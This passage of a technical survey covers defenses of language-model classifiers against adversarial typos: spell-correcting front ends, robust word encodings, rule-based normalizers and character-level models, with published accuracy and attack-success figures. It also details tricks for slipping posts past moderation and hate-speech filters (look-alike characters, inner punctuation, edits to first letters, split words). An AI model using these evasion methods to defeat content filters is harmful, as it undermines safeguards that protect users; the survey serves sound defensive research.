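The first two vectors are identical, so the network gives the same output for "beuatiful" as for "beautiful". Deleting the "i" changes the vector, and the network has to learn that the new vector also belongs to "beautiful".

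Sakaguchi and colleagues altered every word in their test text except short words and words with digits. They then measured what percentage of the altered words each corrector restored.

| Corrector | Inner letters jumbled | One inner letter deleted | One inner letter inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-character network | 98.96 | 85.74 | 96.70 |
| Enchant, an open-source spell checker | 57.15 | 37.01 | 88.54 |
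| Network that uses letter order | 17.17 | 21.30 | 35.00 |

Apart from capitalization errors, most of the network's remaining errors on jumbled text involved pairs such as "form" and "from" or "trail" and "trial". The words in each pair share a vector even when spelled correctly, so only context can distinguish them. Deletions are harder because they remove information. For example, "mss" could be "mess", "mass" or "miss".

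Sakaguchi and colleagues also trained a version of the network that put all the letters of a word, including the first and last, into one unordered count. It still restored 96.79% of fully jumbled words. A defender worried about swaps at the edges of words could therefore use this version and lose only about two points of accuracy on this test, though accuracy might drop more for words with no exact match in the vocabulary.

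### What to do with unknown words

All these figures cover only the 10,000 words in the network's vocabulary. Pruthi and colleagues object that if only vocabulary words count, a network could learn a few words, ignore the rest and still score 100%. Rare words matter a great deal in an attack, because an attacker will look for words the corrector doesn't know.

Pruthi and colleagues put a semi-character network in front of the film-review classifiers from the previous section. Their version reads the sentence in both directions and has an extra output for "unknown word". They compared three ways of handling that output:

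- **Pass-through** leaves the word as the writer typed it, including any typo.
- **Neutral replacement** puts in the word "a", which is about as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.
- **A background model** makes a second attempt, using a network trained on 54,000 other film reviews with a vocabulary of 78,470 words.

To measure word errors, they put a random typo in every word of four or more letters, except very common ones. The background model left 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.2% for pass-through and 10.6% for neutral replacement. After the Deadline, the best freely available spell checker they found, left 11.2% wrong. The large network left 8.7% wrong when used for every word. It worked better as a backup than as the main recognizer because its word frequencies came from a different set of reviews and it had many more words to choose between.

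### Counting the attacker's options

Counting word errors assumes that every typo is equally likely. But an attacker needs only one typo that leads to a harmful output, so the variety of outputs the recognizer can produce also matters. Pruthi and colleagues call this variety the recognizer's sensitivity.

Let *x′*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x′*<sub>n</sub> be the *n* altered versions of a sentence that an attack can produce. Let *W* be the word recognizer, and let *V* turn its output into the form that the classifier reads, such as a list of token numbers. Write *u*(…) for the number of different items in a list and *E* for the average over sentences. Then:

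sensitivity = *E* [ *u*( *V*(*W*(*x′*<sub>1</sub>)), …, *V*(*W*(*x′*<sub>n</sub>)) ) / *n* ]

Suppose an attacker has ten misspellings of "delightful". The recognizer restores six of them and returns "unknown word" for the other four.

- With pass-through, the classifier may receive "delightful" or any of four different misspellings. That makes five distinct inputs, and the sensitivity is 5/10, or 50%.
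- With neutral replacement, it receives either "delightful" or "a", so the sensitivity is 20%.
- With a background model that restores two of the four and turns the others into "doubtful" and "deceitful", it receives one of three words, so the sensitivity is 30%.

The background model makes two word errors in this example and neutral replacement makes four. But with neutral replacement, an attacker can at most erase the word, whereas the background model gives the attacker two words that could turn a good review into a bad one.

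The percentages can be compared only within one kind of edit, because *n* varies so much between kinds. "Beautiful" has six possible swaps of neighboring inner letters. A recognizer that gave the same output for all six would have a sensitivity of 1/6, or about 17%, even though the attacker gained nothing. This explains why neutral replacement had a sensitivity of 17.5% for swaps and only 0.8% for insertions, although insertions did much more damage.

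### Accuracy under attack

Pruthi and colleagues tested the recognizer and classifier together with the same attack they had used on undefended classifiers. The table shows results for the BERT classifier in percent, with word errors and sensitivity measured over all four kinds of edit.

| Front end | Word errors | Sensitivity | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, one edit | Accuracy, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
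| None | – | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| After the Deadline | 11.2 | – | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Pass-through | 10.2 | 30.3 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Background model | 6.9 | 14.7 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Neutral replacement | 10.6 | 11.3 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Every front end beat adversarial training, which reached 47.0% accuracy against one edit. According to Pruthi and colleagues, this is because a recognizer learns the correct spelling of each word directly, while a classifier trained on misspelled reviews learns about spelling only through the label of the whole review.

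Neutral replacement did best under attack, even though it got more words wrong than the background model. Against swaps alone, its accuracy stayed at 88.3% with no edits, one edit or two, because swapping inner letters leaves the vector unchanged and unknown words all become "a". Deletions, key slips and insertions do change the vector, and accuracy against a single edit was lower, at 81.1% for deletions, 78.8% for key slips and 78.0% for insertions.

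The lead over the background model is only two points, but results from a classifier that reads whole words are further evidence that sensitivity matters. This classifier already treats all unknown strings alike, so pass-through gives the attacker no more options than neutral replacement. Both reached 63.2% against one edit. The background model had the fewest word errors of the three but the highest sensitivity, and it reached 59.6%, only one point above the undefended classifier.

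On a classifier that reads both words and characters, the background model scored 59.4% and pass-through scored 61.5%, even though the background model had lower sensitivity and fewer word errors. Sensitivity and word error rate help explain why a recognizer fails, but they can't replace testing the whole system under attack.

### The cost of replacing unknown words

Neutral replacement lowered clean accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 88.3%. BERT's clean accuracy fell more, from 89% to 84%, on the task of detecting whether two sentences mean the same thing, because neutral replacement altered some correctly spelled names. A review can still be clearly positive without an actor's name, but two news sentences may differ mainly in whom they are about.

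Pass-through kept accuracy on clean text at 89% on this task. It scored 84.5% against one edit and 81.5% against two, while neutral replacement scored 82.5% against both. The test had only 200 sentence pairs, so a one-point difference is two pairs. Still, the five-point loss on clean text makes neutral replacement hard to justify where names matter and attacks are rare.

Correction can lose information without producing a visible error. Sperduti and Moreo point out that text often has no single correct form, as with "labor" and "labour", and that correction can remove traces of dialect. A translator of fiction may need those traces to convey how a character speaks.

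### A typo in every word

One or two edits leave most of a sentence intact, which helps a corrector that relies on context. But Jones et al. tested the neutral-replacement method of Pruthi et al. against an attacker who could make one inner edit in every word. They trained a separate corrector for each of six language tasks and used BERT as the classifier. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Task | Clean, no corrector | Clean, with corrector | Attacked, no corrector | Attacked, with corrector |
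|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 89.6 | 8.7 | 53.2 |
| Paraphrases in news | 87.7 | 80.9 | 10.0 | 30.1 |
| Duplicate questions | 91.3 | 87.6 | 17.4 | 52.0 |
| Whether one sentence supports or contradicts another | 84.6 | 75.9 | 0.7 | 23.0 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 88.6 | 80.5 | 0.7 | 32.3 |
| Whether one text implies another | 71.1 | 54.9 | 1.8 | 21.3 |
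| Average | 86.2 | 78.2 | 6.6 | 35.3 |

The corrector raised average accuracy under attack from 6.6% to 35.3%, but more than half of the clean accuracy was lost. It also harmed clean text more than the film-review results suggest. The last task has two possible answers, so 54.9% is only slightly better than guessing.

Robust accuracy is probably well below 35.3%, because that figure was measured with the same weak attack that Jones and colleagues used against noise augmentation. The attack tried only four random typos for short words and only deletions for longer ones, so it made little use of insertions, which did the most damage to the same defense in Pruthi and colleagues' tests.

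A word recognizer's exact robustness to typos is hard to compute. Its output for one word depends on the surrounding words, so a typo in one place can change the correction in another, and checking a sentence would mean running the recognizer on every combination of typos. Jones and colleagues avoid this problem by ignoring context and using a fixed code for each word. A recognizer that relies on the first and last letters of each word is also vulnerable to attackers who can edit those letters.

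### Repairing text with rules

People trying to get a post past a moderation system often use simpler tricks than well-chosen typos, such as putting periods between letters, switching to decorative fonts or writing "k!ll". *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a preprocessing step from Meta that reverses such tricks with hand-written rules and needs no training.

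One rule counts the punctuation marks inside each word, ignoring those at either end. If a word has more than a set number and doesn't look like a web address, the program removes the marks and rejoins the letters. Another rule uses tables to turn unusual Unicode characters into the keyboard characters they resemble. A third uses a list of abusive words to find versions in which punctuation replaces some of the inner letters. The program handles about 77 texts a second on an ordinary server processor.

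Bitton and colleagues tested it on posts that people had written to fool hate-speech classifiers. The classifier in the table had already been trained on such posts in several rounds.

| Change to the text | Score without the normalizer | Score with the normalizer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.27 | 80.27 |
| Invisible characters | 46.87 | 80.38 |
| Decorative fonts | 50.43 | 78.91 |
| Look-alike Unicode characters | 59.34 | 79.08 |
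| Punctuation inside words | 50.74 | 56.43 |
| Extra spaces | 45.84 | 52.05 |
| Keyboard look-alikes, such as "@" for "a" | 56.17 | 56.19 |
| Ordinary typos | 61.81 | 61.74 |

The rules restored almost the full score where each strange character had one obvious replacement, and they had no effect on clean text. They did little about extra punctuation and spaces, and nothing about ordinary typos. For example, they left "Augmentde texht" unchanged. Correcting it would require some knowledge of words, which Bitton and colleagues ruled out as too slow.

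Bitton and colleagues also asked security specialists to write hateful posts that would get past the system, and gave them the program's code halfway through. On the resulting 98 posts, the normalizer raised the average score of five classifiers from 39.52 to 41.32. That gain of 1.8 points is equivalent to fewer than two posts, though the researchers consider it sufficient even against such attackers. The specialists mostly used typos and keyboard look-alikes, which the rules didn't cover, and some repeated letters or replaced words with emojis. A developer can add a rule for each trick faster than they can retrain a classifier, but attackers can still switch to one the rules don't cover yet.

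More recent systems combine rules with ordinary spell checkers. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) run each email through a program called Autocorrect, limited to two edits per word. They then use a second program to split words that have run together, so that "apayment" becomes "a payment". They rejected another spell checker because it relied too heavily on word frequency and made unnecessary changes. Noisy-channel correctors have the same fault with rare names. Misspellings used to be one of the signs of a phishing email, but a classifier that reads only corrected text can no longer use them.

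### Language models as correctors

Large language models use context much better than the recurrent networks of 2019 and recognize far more names. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) proposed prompting a large language model to rewrite attacked text before it reaches a classifier. The rewritten text should keep the original meaning, and the defender doesn't need to know what kind of attack to expect.

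Getting a language model to leave correct text alone is difficult. According to *Chinese Spelling Correction* (2025), a survey of the field, language models often replace uncommon but correct expressions with more common ones, and they alter names, punctuation and dates. In one example, a writer had used the wrong first character in the Chinese word for a graduation party. The language model kept the wrong character and changed the next one, which turned the event into a birthday party. In noisy-channel terms, the model gave too much weight to what people usually write relative to what this writer had typed.

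Better prompts reduce false corrections. *Encode Errors* (2026) tests ways of choosing the worked examples in a grammar-correction prompt. With Llama 3.1-8B and Romanian text, a better choice of examples lowered the number of false corrections from 1,603 to 1,153, while the model still found about as many real errors.

Speed is another obstacle, since correcting text first delays every request, including those without typos. In *Low-Latency Spell Correction for Japanese Music Search Queries*, Garg, Tandon and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, with a small corrector they had trained for Amazon's music search. They used 1,618 queries, 28.7% of which were already correct.

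| Measure | Claude Haiku | Small trained corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct queries left unchanged | 53.45% | 88.36% |
| Misspelled queries changed in any way | 98.79% | 71.98% |
| All queries with exactly the right output | 48.27% | 41.09% |
| Time per query | about 800 ms | under 4 ms |

Claude Haiku gave the right output more often overall, but it altered almost half of the queries that needed no correction. Its mistakes were also larger. It tended to expand short queries into what the user might have meant, and once returned the full band name Mr.Children when the correct output was much shorter. Garg and colleagues gave it instructions and information from the music catalog but did not train it for the task, so the comparison is better evidence about prompting than about what a language model could learn to do.

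The small corrector learned to leave correct queries unchanged because its training data contained four correctly spelled queries for every misspelled one. The misspellings were also realistic, such as slips between neighboring keys on Japanese phone keyboards. When Garg and colleagues trained the same network on random typos instead, it left only 74.57% of correct queries unchanged and gave the right output for 25.73% of all queries.

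Cautious correction suits a search engine, where a false correction can hide a song that somebody typed correctly, but it is less suitable for a security filter. The small corrector left unchanged 28% of queries misspelled by users or by a program that imitates them. An attacker could instead try many misspellings and keep one that the corrector doesn't change.

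## Mapping words and their misspellings to shared codes

The robust encoding of Jones and colleagues gives a word and most of its misspellings the same code, and the main model receives only the codes. Unlike a spelling corrector, it doesn't have to infer which word the writer meant. If no edit available to the attacker changes a sentence's codes, the model's answer can't change either.

The drawback is that different words sometimes have to share a code too. "Form" and "from" differ by one swap of adjacent letters, so a code that covers every typo of one must also cover the other.

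### From words to codes

Let *α* be the encoding function and *g* the model that reads the codes. The system's answer to a sentence *x* is then

*f(x)* = *g*(*α(x)*)

The function *α* encodes each word separately and ignores the words around it. Jones and colleagues built and used it in four steps:

1. Take the 100,000 most frequent words in a large collection of American English.
2. Group them into clusters and give each cluster one code.
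3. Replace every word in the training data with its code, and train an ordinary model on the result.
4. Encode each new input in the same way before the model reads it.

Jones and colleagues used the most frequent word in each cluster as its code, instead of an arbitrary symbol, because BERT has already learned a great deal about English words. An encoded sentence is therefore a string of English words, though often a strange one. The same codes were used for six tasks, but BERT had to be trained on encoded text for each one.

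Most typos are not among the 100,000 vocabulary words. A string outside the vocabulary gets the code of the most frequent vocabulary word it could be a typo of, or a special code for unknown words if there is no such word. As in the earlier tests, a typo is one edit to a word that uses only lowercase letters and leaves the first and last letters unchanged.

### Stability and fidelity

The main design decision is which words should share a code. Jones and colleagues score a clustering *C* on two properties that trade off against each other.

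Stability is high when the typos of a word lead to few different codes. Let *ρ(w)* be the share of running text that the word *w* makes up, and let *K(w)* be the number of different codes that *w* and its permitted typos receive. Then:

Stab(*C*) = − Σ *ρ(w)* *K(w)*

with the sum over all words in the vocabulary. The best possible value is −1, which means that no permitted typo ever changes a code.

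Fidelity is high when the codes still distinguish the words that matter. Give each word *w* a vector *v*<sub>w</sub> with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. Let *μ*<sub>w</sub> be the average of the vectors in its cluster, weighted by frequency. Then:

Fid(*C*) = − Σ *ρ(w)* ‖*v*<sub>w</sub> − *μ*<sub>w</sub>‖²

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The best possible value is 0, when every word has its own code.

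For a cluster of two words with frequencies *p* and *q*, the formula gives a loss of 2*pq*/(*p* + *q*). If each word makes up 1% of a text, the loss is 0.01. If one makes up 1% and the other 0.01%, the loss is only 0.0002. The second loss is smaller because the shared code almost always stands for the common word in training. The model learns to treat the code as that word, which hurts only the few sentences that contain the rare word.

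Codes can easily resist typos or keep words distinct if the other goal is ignored. If every word had the same code, no typo could change it, but the model could tell sentences apart only by their length. Giving each word its own code would preserve all information about vocabulary words, but many typos would change a word's code to another word's.

### A five-word example

Jones and colleagues illustrate the choice with a vocabulary of five words: "at", "abet", "about", "aunt" and "abrupt". Their simpler method begins by drawing a line between any two words that share a typo. Under their rules, there are five such pairs:

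| Pair | A shared typo | How each word becomes it |
|---|---|---|
| at, abet | aet | "at" gains an "e"; "abet" loses its "b" |
| at, aunt | aut | "at" gains a "u"; "aunt" loses its "n" |
| abet, aunt | abnt | "n" replaces "e" in "abet"; "b" replaces "u" in "aunt" |
| abet, about | abot | "o" replaces "e" in "abet"; "about" loses its "u" |
| about, abrupt | abrut | "r" replaces "o" in "about"; "abrupt" loses its "p" |

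The string "aet" can have only one code. If "at" and "abet" had different codes, the code for "aet" would differ from at least one of them, and the attacker could change that word's code by replacing the word with "aet". Perfect stability therefore requires every linked pair of words to share a code.

The method gives one code to each connected component, a group of words linked by shared typos, either directly or through other words. "At" and "about" have no typo in common, because one edit makes "at" at most three letters long and leaves "about" with at least four. But "abet" shares a typo with each of them, so all three words get the same code. This is a poor tradeoff, since "at" and "about" are very common and "abet" is rare.

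Agglomerative clustering, the other method, accepts a little instability to keep such words apart. It looks for a clustering with a high value of

Φ(*C*) = *γ* Fid(*C*) + (1 − *γ*) Stab(*C*)

where the weight *γ* lies between 0 and 1. The procedure starts with each word in its own cluster and considers every pair of clusters with a line between them. It carries out the merger that raises Φ the most, then repeats until no merger raises it. With *γ* = 0 only stability counts, and the best answer is the connected components. With *γ* = 1 only fidelity counts, and every word keeps its own code.

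Suppose that "at" makes up 60% of a text written in these five words, "about" 30%, "aunt" 5%, "abrupt" 4% and "abet" 1%. With *γ* = 0.3, the value that Jones and colleagues used, three ways of assigning codes score as follows:

| Words that share a code | Stability | Fidelity | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | −1.00 | −0.546 | −0.864 |
| None | −1.12 | 0 | −0.784 |
| "at" with "aunt"; "abet" with "about" and "abrupt" | −1.01 | −0.180 | −0.761 |

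The procedure reaches the last row in three merges. It joins "at" to "aunt" and "about" to "abrupt", then adds "abet" to the cluster with "about". Merging the two remaining clusters would lower Φ to −0.864, so the procedure stops.

In this clustering, only "abet" has typos that lead to more than one code. The typo "aet" could come from "at" or "abet" and gets the code of "at", the more frequent word. The rule for unseen typos thus moves the instability onto rare words, where it has little effect. Here, "abet" adds 0.01 to the instability because it makes up 1% of the text and has one extra code.

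### Checking every variant

The film reviews in the standard test set have about 10<sup>97</sup> variants each under these rules. Jones and colleagues could still compute exact robust accuracy because the model takes only the variants' codes as input, and each review's variants map to few distinct codes.

The sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants, but a program can find the code of every form of each word with 78 + 182 + 78 + 390 = 728 lookups. If the forms of "miserable" map to two codes and the forms of each other word map to one, the variants produce only two encoded sentences. If the model classifies both correctly, it is right on every variant.

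With agglomerative codes, 66% of film reviews had the same encoding across all their variants. The share averaged 46% over the six tasks and was lowest, at 25%, for deciding whether one text implies another. Jones and colleagues counted the 0.009% of examples with more than 10,000 possible encodings as failures without checking them, so their robust accuracy figures are lower bounds.

The search that Jones and colleagues used to attack other defenses reduced the agglomerative system's accuracy to 73.4%, but the exact calculation gave a robust accuracy of 71.3%, so the search overestimated robustness by 2.1 percentage points. They also limited how many words the attacker could edit per input and found that, on every task, editing four words lowered accuracy as much as editing all of them.

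### Results on six tasks

All figures in the table are percentages, and the main model is BERT throughout.

| Task | No defense, clean | Connected components, clean | Connected components, robust | Agglomerative, clean | Agglomerative, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 80.6 | 80.1 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Paraphrases in news | 87.7 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| Duplicate questions | 91.3 | 84.2 | 82.2 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
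| Whether one sentence supports or contradicts another | 84.6 | 65.7 | 61.4 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 88.6 | 73.3 | 70.5 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
| Whether one text implies another | 71.1 | 52.7 | 46.6 | 59.2 | 49.8 |
| Average | 86.2 | 72.7 | 70.0 | 76.1 | 71.3 |

The average robust accuracy of 71.3% is about twice the typo corrector's 35.3% and almost six times the 12.2% from training on random typos. The real gap is probably larger, because the figures for those two defenses come from a weak attack, while the 71.3% covers every permitted edit.

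The average includes one task on which the defense achieved nothing useful. With agglomerative codes, accuracy at judging whether one text implies another was 49.8%, and a system that always gave the same answer would be right about half the time.

Plain BERT is still the better choice when attacks are rare. It scores 10.1 points higher than the codes on clean text, but 66.8 points lower under the search attack (6.6% against 73.4%). If all errors are equally bad, the codes give more correct answers overall only when more than about 13% of inputs are under attack.

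### Where the lost accuracy went

Most of the 10.1 points were probably lost because the codes erase differences between real words. *FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023) includes an encoded news sentence about the quiz show host Alex Trebek recovering from a minor heart attack in Los Angeles. The encoding changed "Trebek" to "think", "host" to "heart", "minor" to "mother" and "Los" to "less". Across clean and misspelled copies of test sentences, only 67.8% of the encoded words matched the original text.

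"Host" and "heart" don't share a typo, but a chain of words such as "hot" and "heat" can link them. The replacements above all keep the first and last letters, as do those in every other cluster, because no permitted edit changes those letters. So no chain of typos can lead from a word that starts with "h" to one that starts with "m".

Losing a word matters most when the answer depends on it. The agglomerative codes lower the score by 15.5 points on the task about support and contradiction, but by only 3.9 on the one about paraphrases in news. Nguyen and Chen give an example in which Tom testifies against John and, in the next sentence, refuses to turn on his friend. The sentences contradict each other, but they wouldn't if the second were about Tim. Connected-component codes have to treat "Tom" and "Tim" as the same word because each is a typo of the other.

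The *γ* experiments support the same explanation. When Jones and colleagues raised *γ* on the film reviews, fewer words shared codes and clean accuracy rose. But the gap between clean and robust accuracy also widened, so robust accuracy rose at first and then fell. They chose *γ* = 0.3 because it gave the highest robust accuracy on a separate set of reviews.

Jones and colleagues built another set of codes for an attacker who can freely rearrange the inner letters of every word but cannot add, remove or replace letters. Two words need the same code only if they have the same first letter, the same last letter and the same inner letters in any order, as "trail" and "trial" do. No rearrangement can change a word's code, so clean accuracy and robust accuracy are equal. Both averaged 81.4% over the six tasks, 4.8 points below undefended BERT on clean text. A limited search over these rearrangements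 reduced undefended BERT to 15.7%.

Here the loss from using the codes is less than half as large, with the same model, vocabulary and method of replacing words. The loss therefore depends heavily on how many words the permitted edits force to share a code. Some of the remaining 4.8-point loss may come from rare names, which get the code for unknown words if they are not in the vocabulary.

### Relaxing the attacker's restrictions

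Abad Rocamora and colleagues' attack defeated the robust encoding once they lifted certain restrictions. They ran the same test on the typo corrector of Pruthi and colleagues. The table compares the attack success rates in percent, with up to ten edits per review. The encoding used agglomerative codes, and both defenses used BERT as the main model.

| Restriction lifted | Typo corrector | Robust encoding |
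|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| No edits to words under four letters | 74.61 | 0.96 |
| No second edit to the same word | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| No edits to the last letter of a word | 93.91 | 71.72 |
| No edits to the first letter of a word | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| Only lowercase English letters | 99.22 | 98.09 |
| All five | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Restricting the attacker to lowercase letters matters most for both defenses, followed by protecting first letters and then last letters. Lifting the lowercase restriction added 97 points for the encoding but only 29 for the corrector, because the corrector was already failing on most reviews when the attacker obeyed every rule.

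The corrector also did not force attackers to make more edits. Successful unrestricted attacks needed an average of 1.28 edits against the corrected model and 1.47 against plain BERT.

Allowing edits to short words made no difference to the encoding, because the codes already cover typos in short words. A second edit inside a word can lead to a wrong code, but only the code for unknown words or that of a cluster with the same first and last letters, which probably explains why it helped the attacker so little. Changing the first or last letter can also lead to the codes of clusters with different outer letters. If an attacker writes "lovie" for "movie", the lookup is limited to words that begin with "l" and end with "e", and the result will probably be the code of the cluster that contains "love". Adding a space is just as effective, because each half of the split word gets its own code.

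None of this contradicts the original guarantee. Jones and colleagues proved that no permitted set of edits changes the model's answer on certain sentences, and "lovie" was not a permitted edit. The 0.96% success rate under the original rules also fits their exact results. On film reviews, robust accuracy was 2.4 points below the clean accuracy of 83.1%, so about 3% of correctly classified reviews had a permitted variant that the model misclassified.

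A defender could widen the guarantee by building new clusters for a larger set of edits, but this would reduce fidelity. Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, count 26 dictionary words that are one character away from "like". Only nine of them, such as "lime" and "live", keep the same first and last letters. If edits could also change those letters, "bike", "hike" and "likes" would join the cluster, along with their own neighbors. Keeping the first and last letters fixed divides ordinary words into at most 26 × 26 = 676 separate groups. Without that restriction, chains of typos could connect much of the vocabulary.

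Proofs for other kinds of models avoid these restrictions but cover fewer inputs. For instance, the best model on AG-News in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) has a certified accuracy of 38.8% for a single-character edit.

### Using context to choose the word

Jones and colleagues point out that, in principle, a corrector can use context without losing stability. A perfect corrector would restore every misspelled word, so it would be at least as stable as their codes and have higher fidelity. But real correctors make mistakes that depend on the surrounding words, which makes it impossible to check each word's typos separately.

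Nguyen and Chen's system, FiRo, limits how far a mistake can spread. It begins, like the semi-character network, by turning each word into a vector that ignores the order of the inner letters. Let *h*<sub>i</sub> be the vector of word number *i*. FiRo mixes it with the vectors of the two neighboring words:

*a* *h*<sub>i</sub> + ½(1 − *a*)(*h*<sub>i−1</sub> + *h*<sub>i+1</sub>)

where *a* is a weight that the system learns. It then lists the vocabulary words within one edit of the typed string, usually far fewer than 100, and picks the one whose vector fits the mixture best. A typo can therefore influence the output for three words at most. And because the choice is different for each input, "host" can stay "host" in one sentence even if the same system would turn a misspelling into "heart" in another.

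Nguyen and Chen compared the defenses on sentences with up to ten random typos. They measured fidelity as the share of output words that match the original text. Their robustness score is 1 when every misspelled copy of a sentence produces the same output, and lower when the outputs vary.

| Front end | Fidelity | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Robust encoding | 0.678 | 0.931 |
| Typo corrector with a symbol for unknown words | 0.863 | 0.811 |
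| FiRo | 0.910 | 0.962 |

FiRo looks better on both counts, but its results were mixed against an attacker who could query the whole system. With BERT trained on the output of each front end, FiRo had the higher average accuracy when the attacker could alter up to three words, and the robust encoding had the higher accuracy beyond that. Tests with random typos had not revealed this weakness. Nguyen and Chen also caution that heavily altered sentences may no longer have the same correct answer, as with Tom and Tim, so results for them are harder to interpret.

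Developers can also put FiRo in front of an existing model, because BERT performed almost as well with it after training on ordinary text as after training on FiRo's output. Robust encodings change too many words to be used this way. FiRo also beat the robust encoding at every level of attack on the task of finding the names of people, places and organizations, probably because the encoding can turn names into unrelated words, such as "Trebek" into "think".

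In *Robust Embeddings via Distributions*, Selby, Wang and colleagues (2021) also use context, but they keep several candidates for each typed word instead of choosing one. They weight each candidate by the probability BERT assigns to it in that context, multiplied by a factor that falls as its Levenshtein distance from the typed string grows. To classify a sentence, they draw several complete versions of it according to these weights, run the classifier on each and average the results. For example, "acress" could enter the classifier as "actress" in most versions and "across" in a few.

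They tested this on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with news paraphrases in which each word had a 50% chance of a random misspelling. The score rose from 0.442 to 0.812, compared with 0.766 for using the closest vocabulary word. On clean text, the score rose from 0.848 to 0.859, but it fell from 0.864 to 0.838 on the task about support and contradiction. All of the misspellings were random or came from lists of common errors, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker chooses them.

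### Digits, punctuation and spaces

*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) handles edits that the original codes leave out, such as writing "0" for "o" or "@" for "a". It extends Soundex, an older system that gives the same code to surnames that sound alike. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. The extended version can also keep more of the opening letters, which separates more words but misses more misspellings, much as a higher *γ* does. Le, Lee and colleagues used the codes to collect over 600,000 unusual spellings that people had written online, mainly to build an attack. They did not test the codes as a replacement for the words a classifier reads.

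Bhalerao and colleagues, working with Facebook, combined word clusters with hand-written rules that remove repeated separators, as in "t-e-x-t" or "l i k e", and convert look-alike characters. The system then clusters the vocabulary by spelling, picks one reference word from each cluster and describes any new string by its similarity to each reference word. For two different strings, the similarity is the length of the shorter one divided by their Levenshtein distance. This gives 4/1 = 4 for "like" and "lime" and 4/3 for "like" and "bone".

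A small neural network turns these similarities into a vector that also reflects the contexts in which the word appears. A typo slightly changes this vector, which rules out checking a few codes one by one. But the method can represent strings that are more than one permitted edit away from every known word.

Bhalerao and colleagues tested their method on posts that beg for likes and shares. They measured the chance that the classifier ranks a random offending post above a random harmless one. Altering the posts lowered this figure from 0.70 to 0.67 for the new method and from 0.76 to 0.64 for a classifier that used vectors built from short letter sequences. The new method was therefore better on altered posts but worse on ordinary ones. Stray spaces remained a problem because the program still treated "Pl ease" as two words, and the researchers left joining neighboring pieces to future work.

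*BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021) handles changed spacing by considering several ways to divide the text. For a string such as "isdriving", it compares every stretch of letters with the entries in BERT's vocabulary and lists possible divisions, each with a probability based on the number of edits it needs. BERT then uses the rest of the sentence to adjust the probabilities of the words within each division. Finally, GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, helps choose the most plausible complete sentence.

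On most kinds of attack, this perfectly restored 15 to 35 percentage points more sentences than an ordinary spell checker or the corrector of Pruthi and colleagues, and its lead was larger when the attack removed spaces. A version with extra rules for particular attacks did about as well as 27 people Keller and colleagues hired to restore the same kinds of sentences. The attacks did not adapt to the defense, and the program introduced some errors into clean text. Its mistakes also tend to be fluent. For example, it turned "Two larg dog runnin in some grass" into a sentence about a single large dog.

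## Models that read characters or bytes instead of word pieces

Spelling correctors and robust encodings deal with typos before the main model reads the text. Another approach is to change the units the model reads. When "development" becomes "develpoment", a subword tokenizer replaces one token with four different ones. A model that reads letters receives the same eleven letters with two of them swapped. Adding or dropping a letter shifts the later letters by one place but doesn't change them.

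Subword tokenizers turn small character edits into much larger changes in the token sequence. Across the five tokenizers in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), character edits changed the sequence about six to ten times as much as word edits at the same rate.

Some alternatives to word-piece models read characters, and others read bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and most Chinese characters three. A byte model needs only 256 input vectors to represent any string.

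Models that read characters or bytes must process longer sequences. *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) found that the average token in a large multilingual collection covers 4.1 bytes. Most language models are transformers, which apply the same layers at every position and also compare positions with one another, a step called attention. With four times as many positions, the layers need four times the computation and full attention needs sixteen times. The designs below differ mainly in how they limit this extra computation.

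### One vector per word

*CharacterBERT* (2020) avoids longer sequences by keeping one position per word. It replaces BERT's table of token vectors with a small network that builds each word's vector from its letters:

1. Look up a vector of 16 numbers for each character.
2. Slide filters over the word that respond to patterns of one to seven neighboring characters.
3. For each filter, keep only its strongest response anywhere in the word. This gives 2,048 numbers.
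4. Pass these through a few more layers to get a vector of 768 numbers, the size that BERT expects.

A typo affects only the filter positions that cover it. "Miserable" contains seven groups of three letters, and changing the "r" to a "z" alters three of them. Longer filters are more exposed. Every group of seven letters in the word includes the "r", and the seven-character filters supply half of the 2,048 numbers.

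The researchers tested CharacterBERT's handling of typos on a medical task that asks whether one clinical statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They gave each test word a fixed chance of one random character insertion, deletion, substitution or swap. CharacterBERT scored less than one point above an equivalent BERT on clean text and about five points above it when 40% of the words had typos. Both models improved after training on typos, and CharacterBERT stayed ahead.

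Pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, took 55 hours for CharacterBERT and 26.5 for BERT. Once trained, CharacterBERT ran slightly faster than BERT because it never splits a word into several pieces. But its input must still be divided into words, so a stray space that turns "miserable" into "mise rable" makes it produce two vectors for strings that are not words.

### Shortening the sequence

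*CANINE* (2021) reads characters without first dividing the text into words. Unicode has far too many characters to conveniently store a separate vector for each, so the model uses eight smaller tables. Each table has its own fixed formula that assigns every character to a row, and the model joins a character's eight rows into one vector. Two characters may share a row in one table, but they are very unlikely to share all eight.

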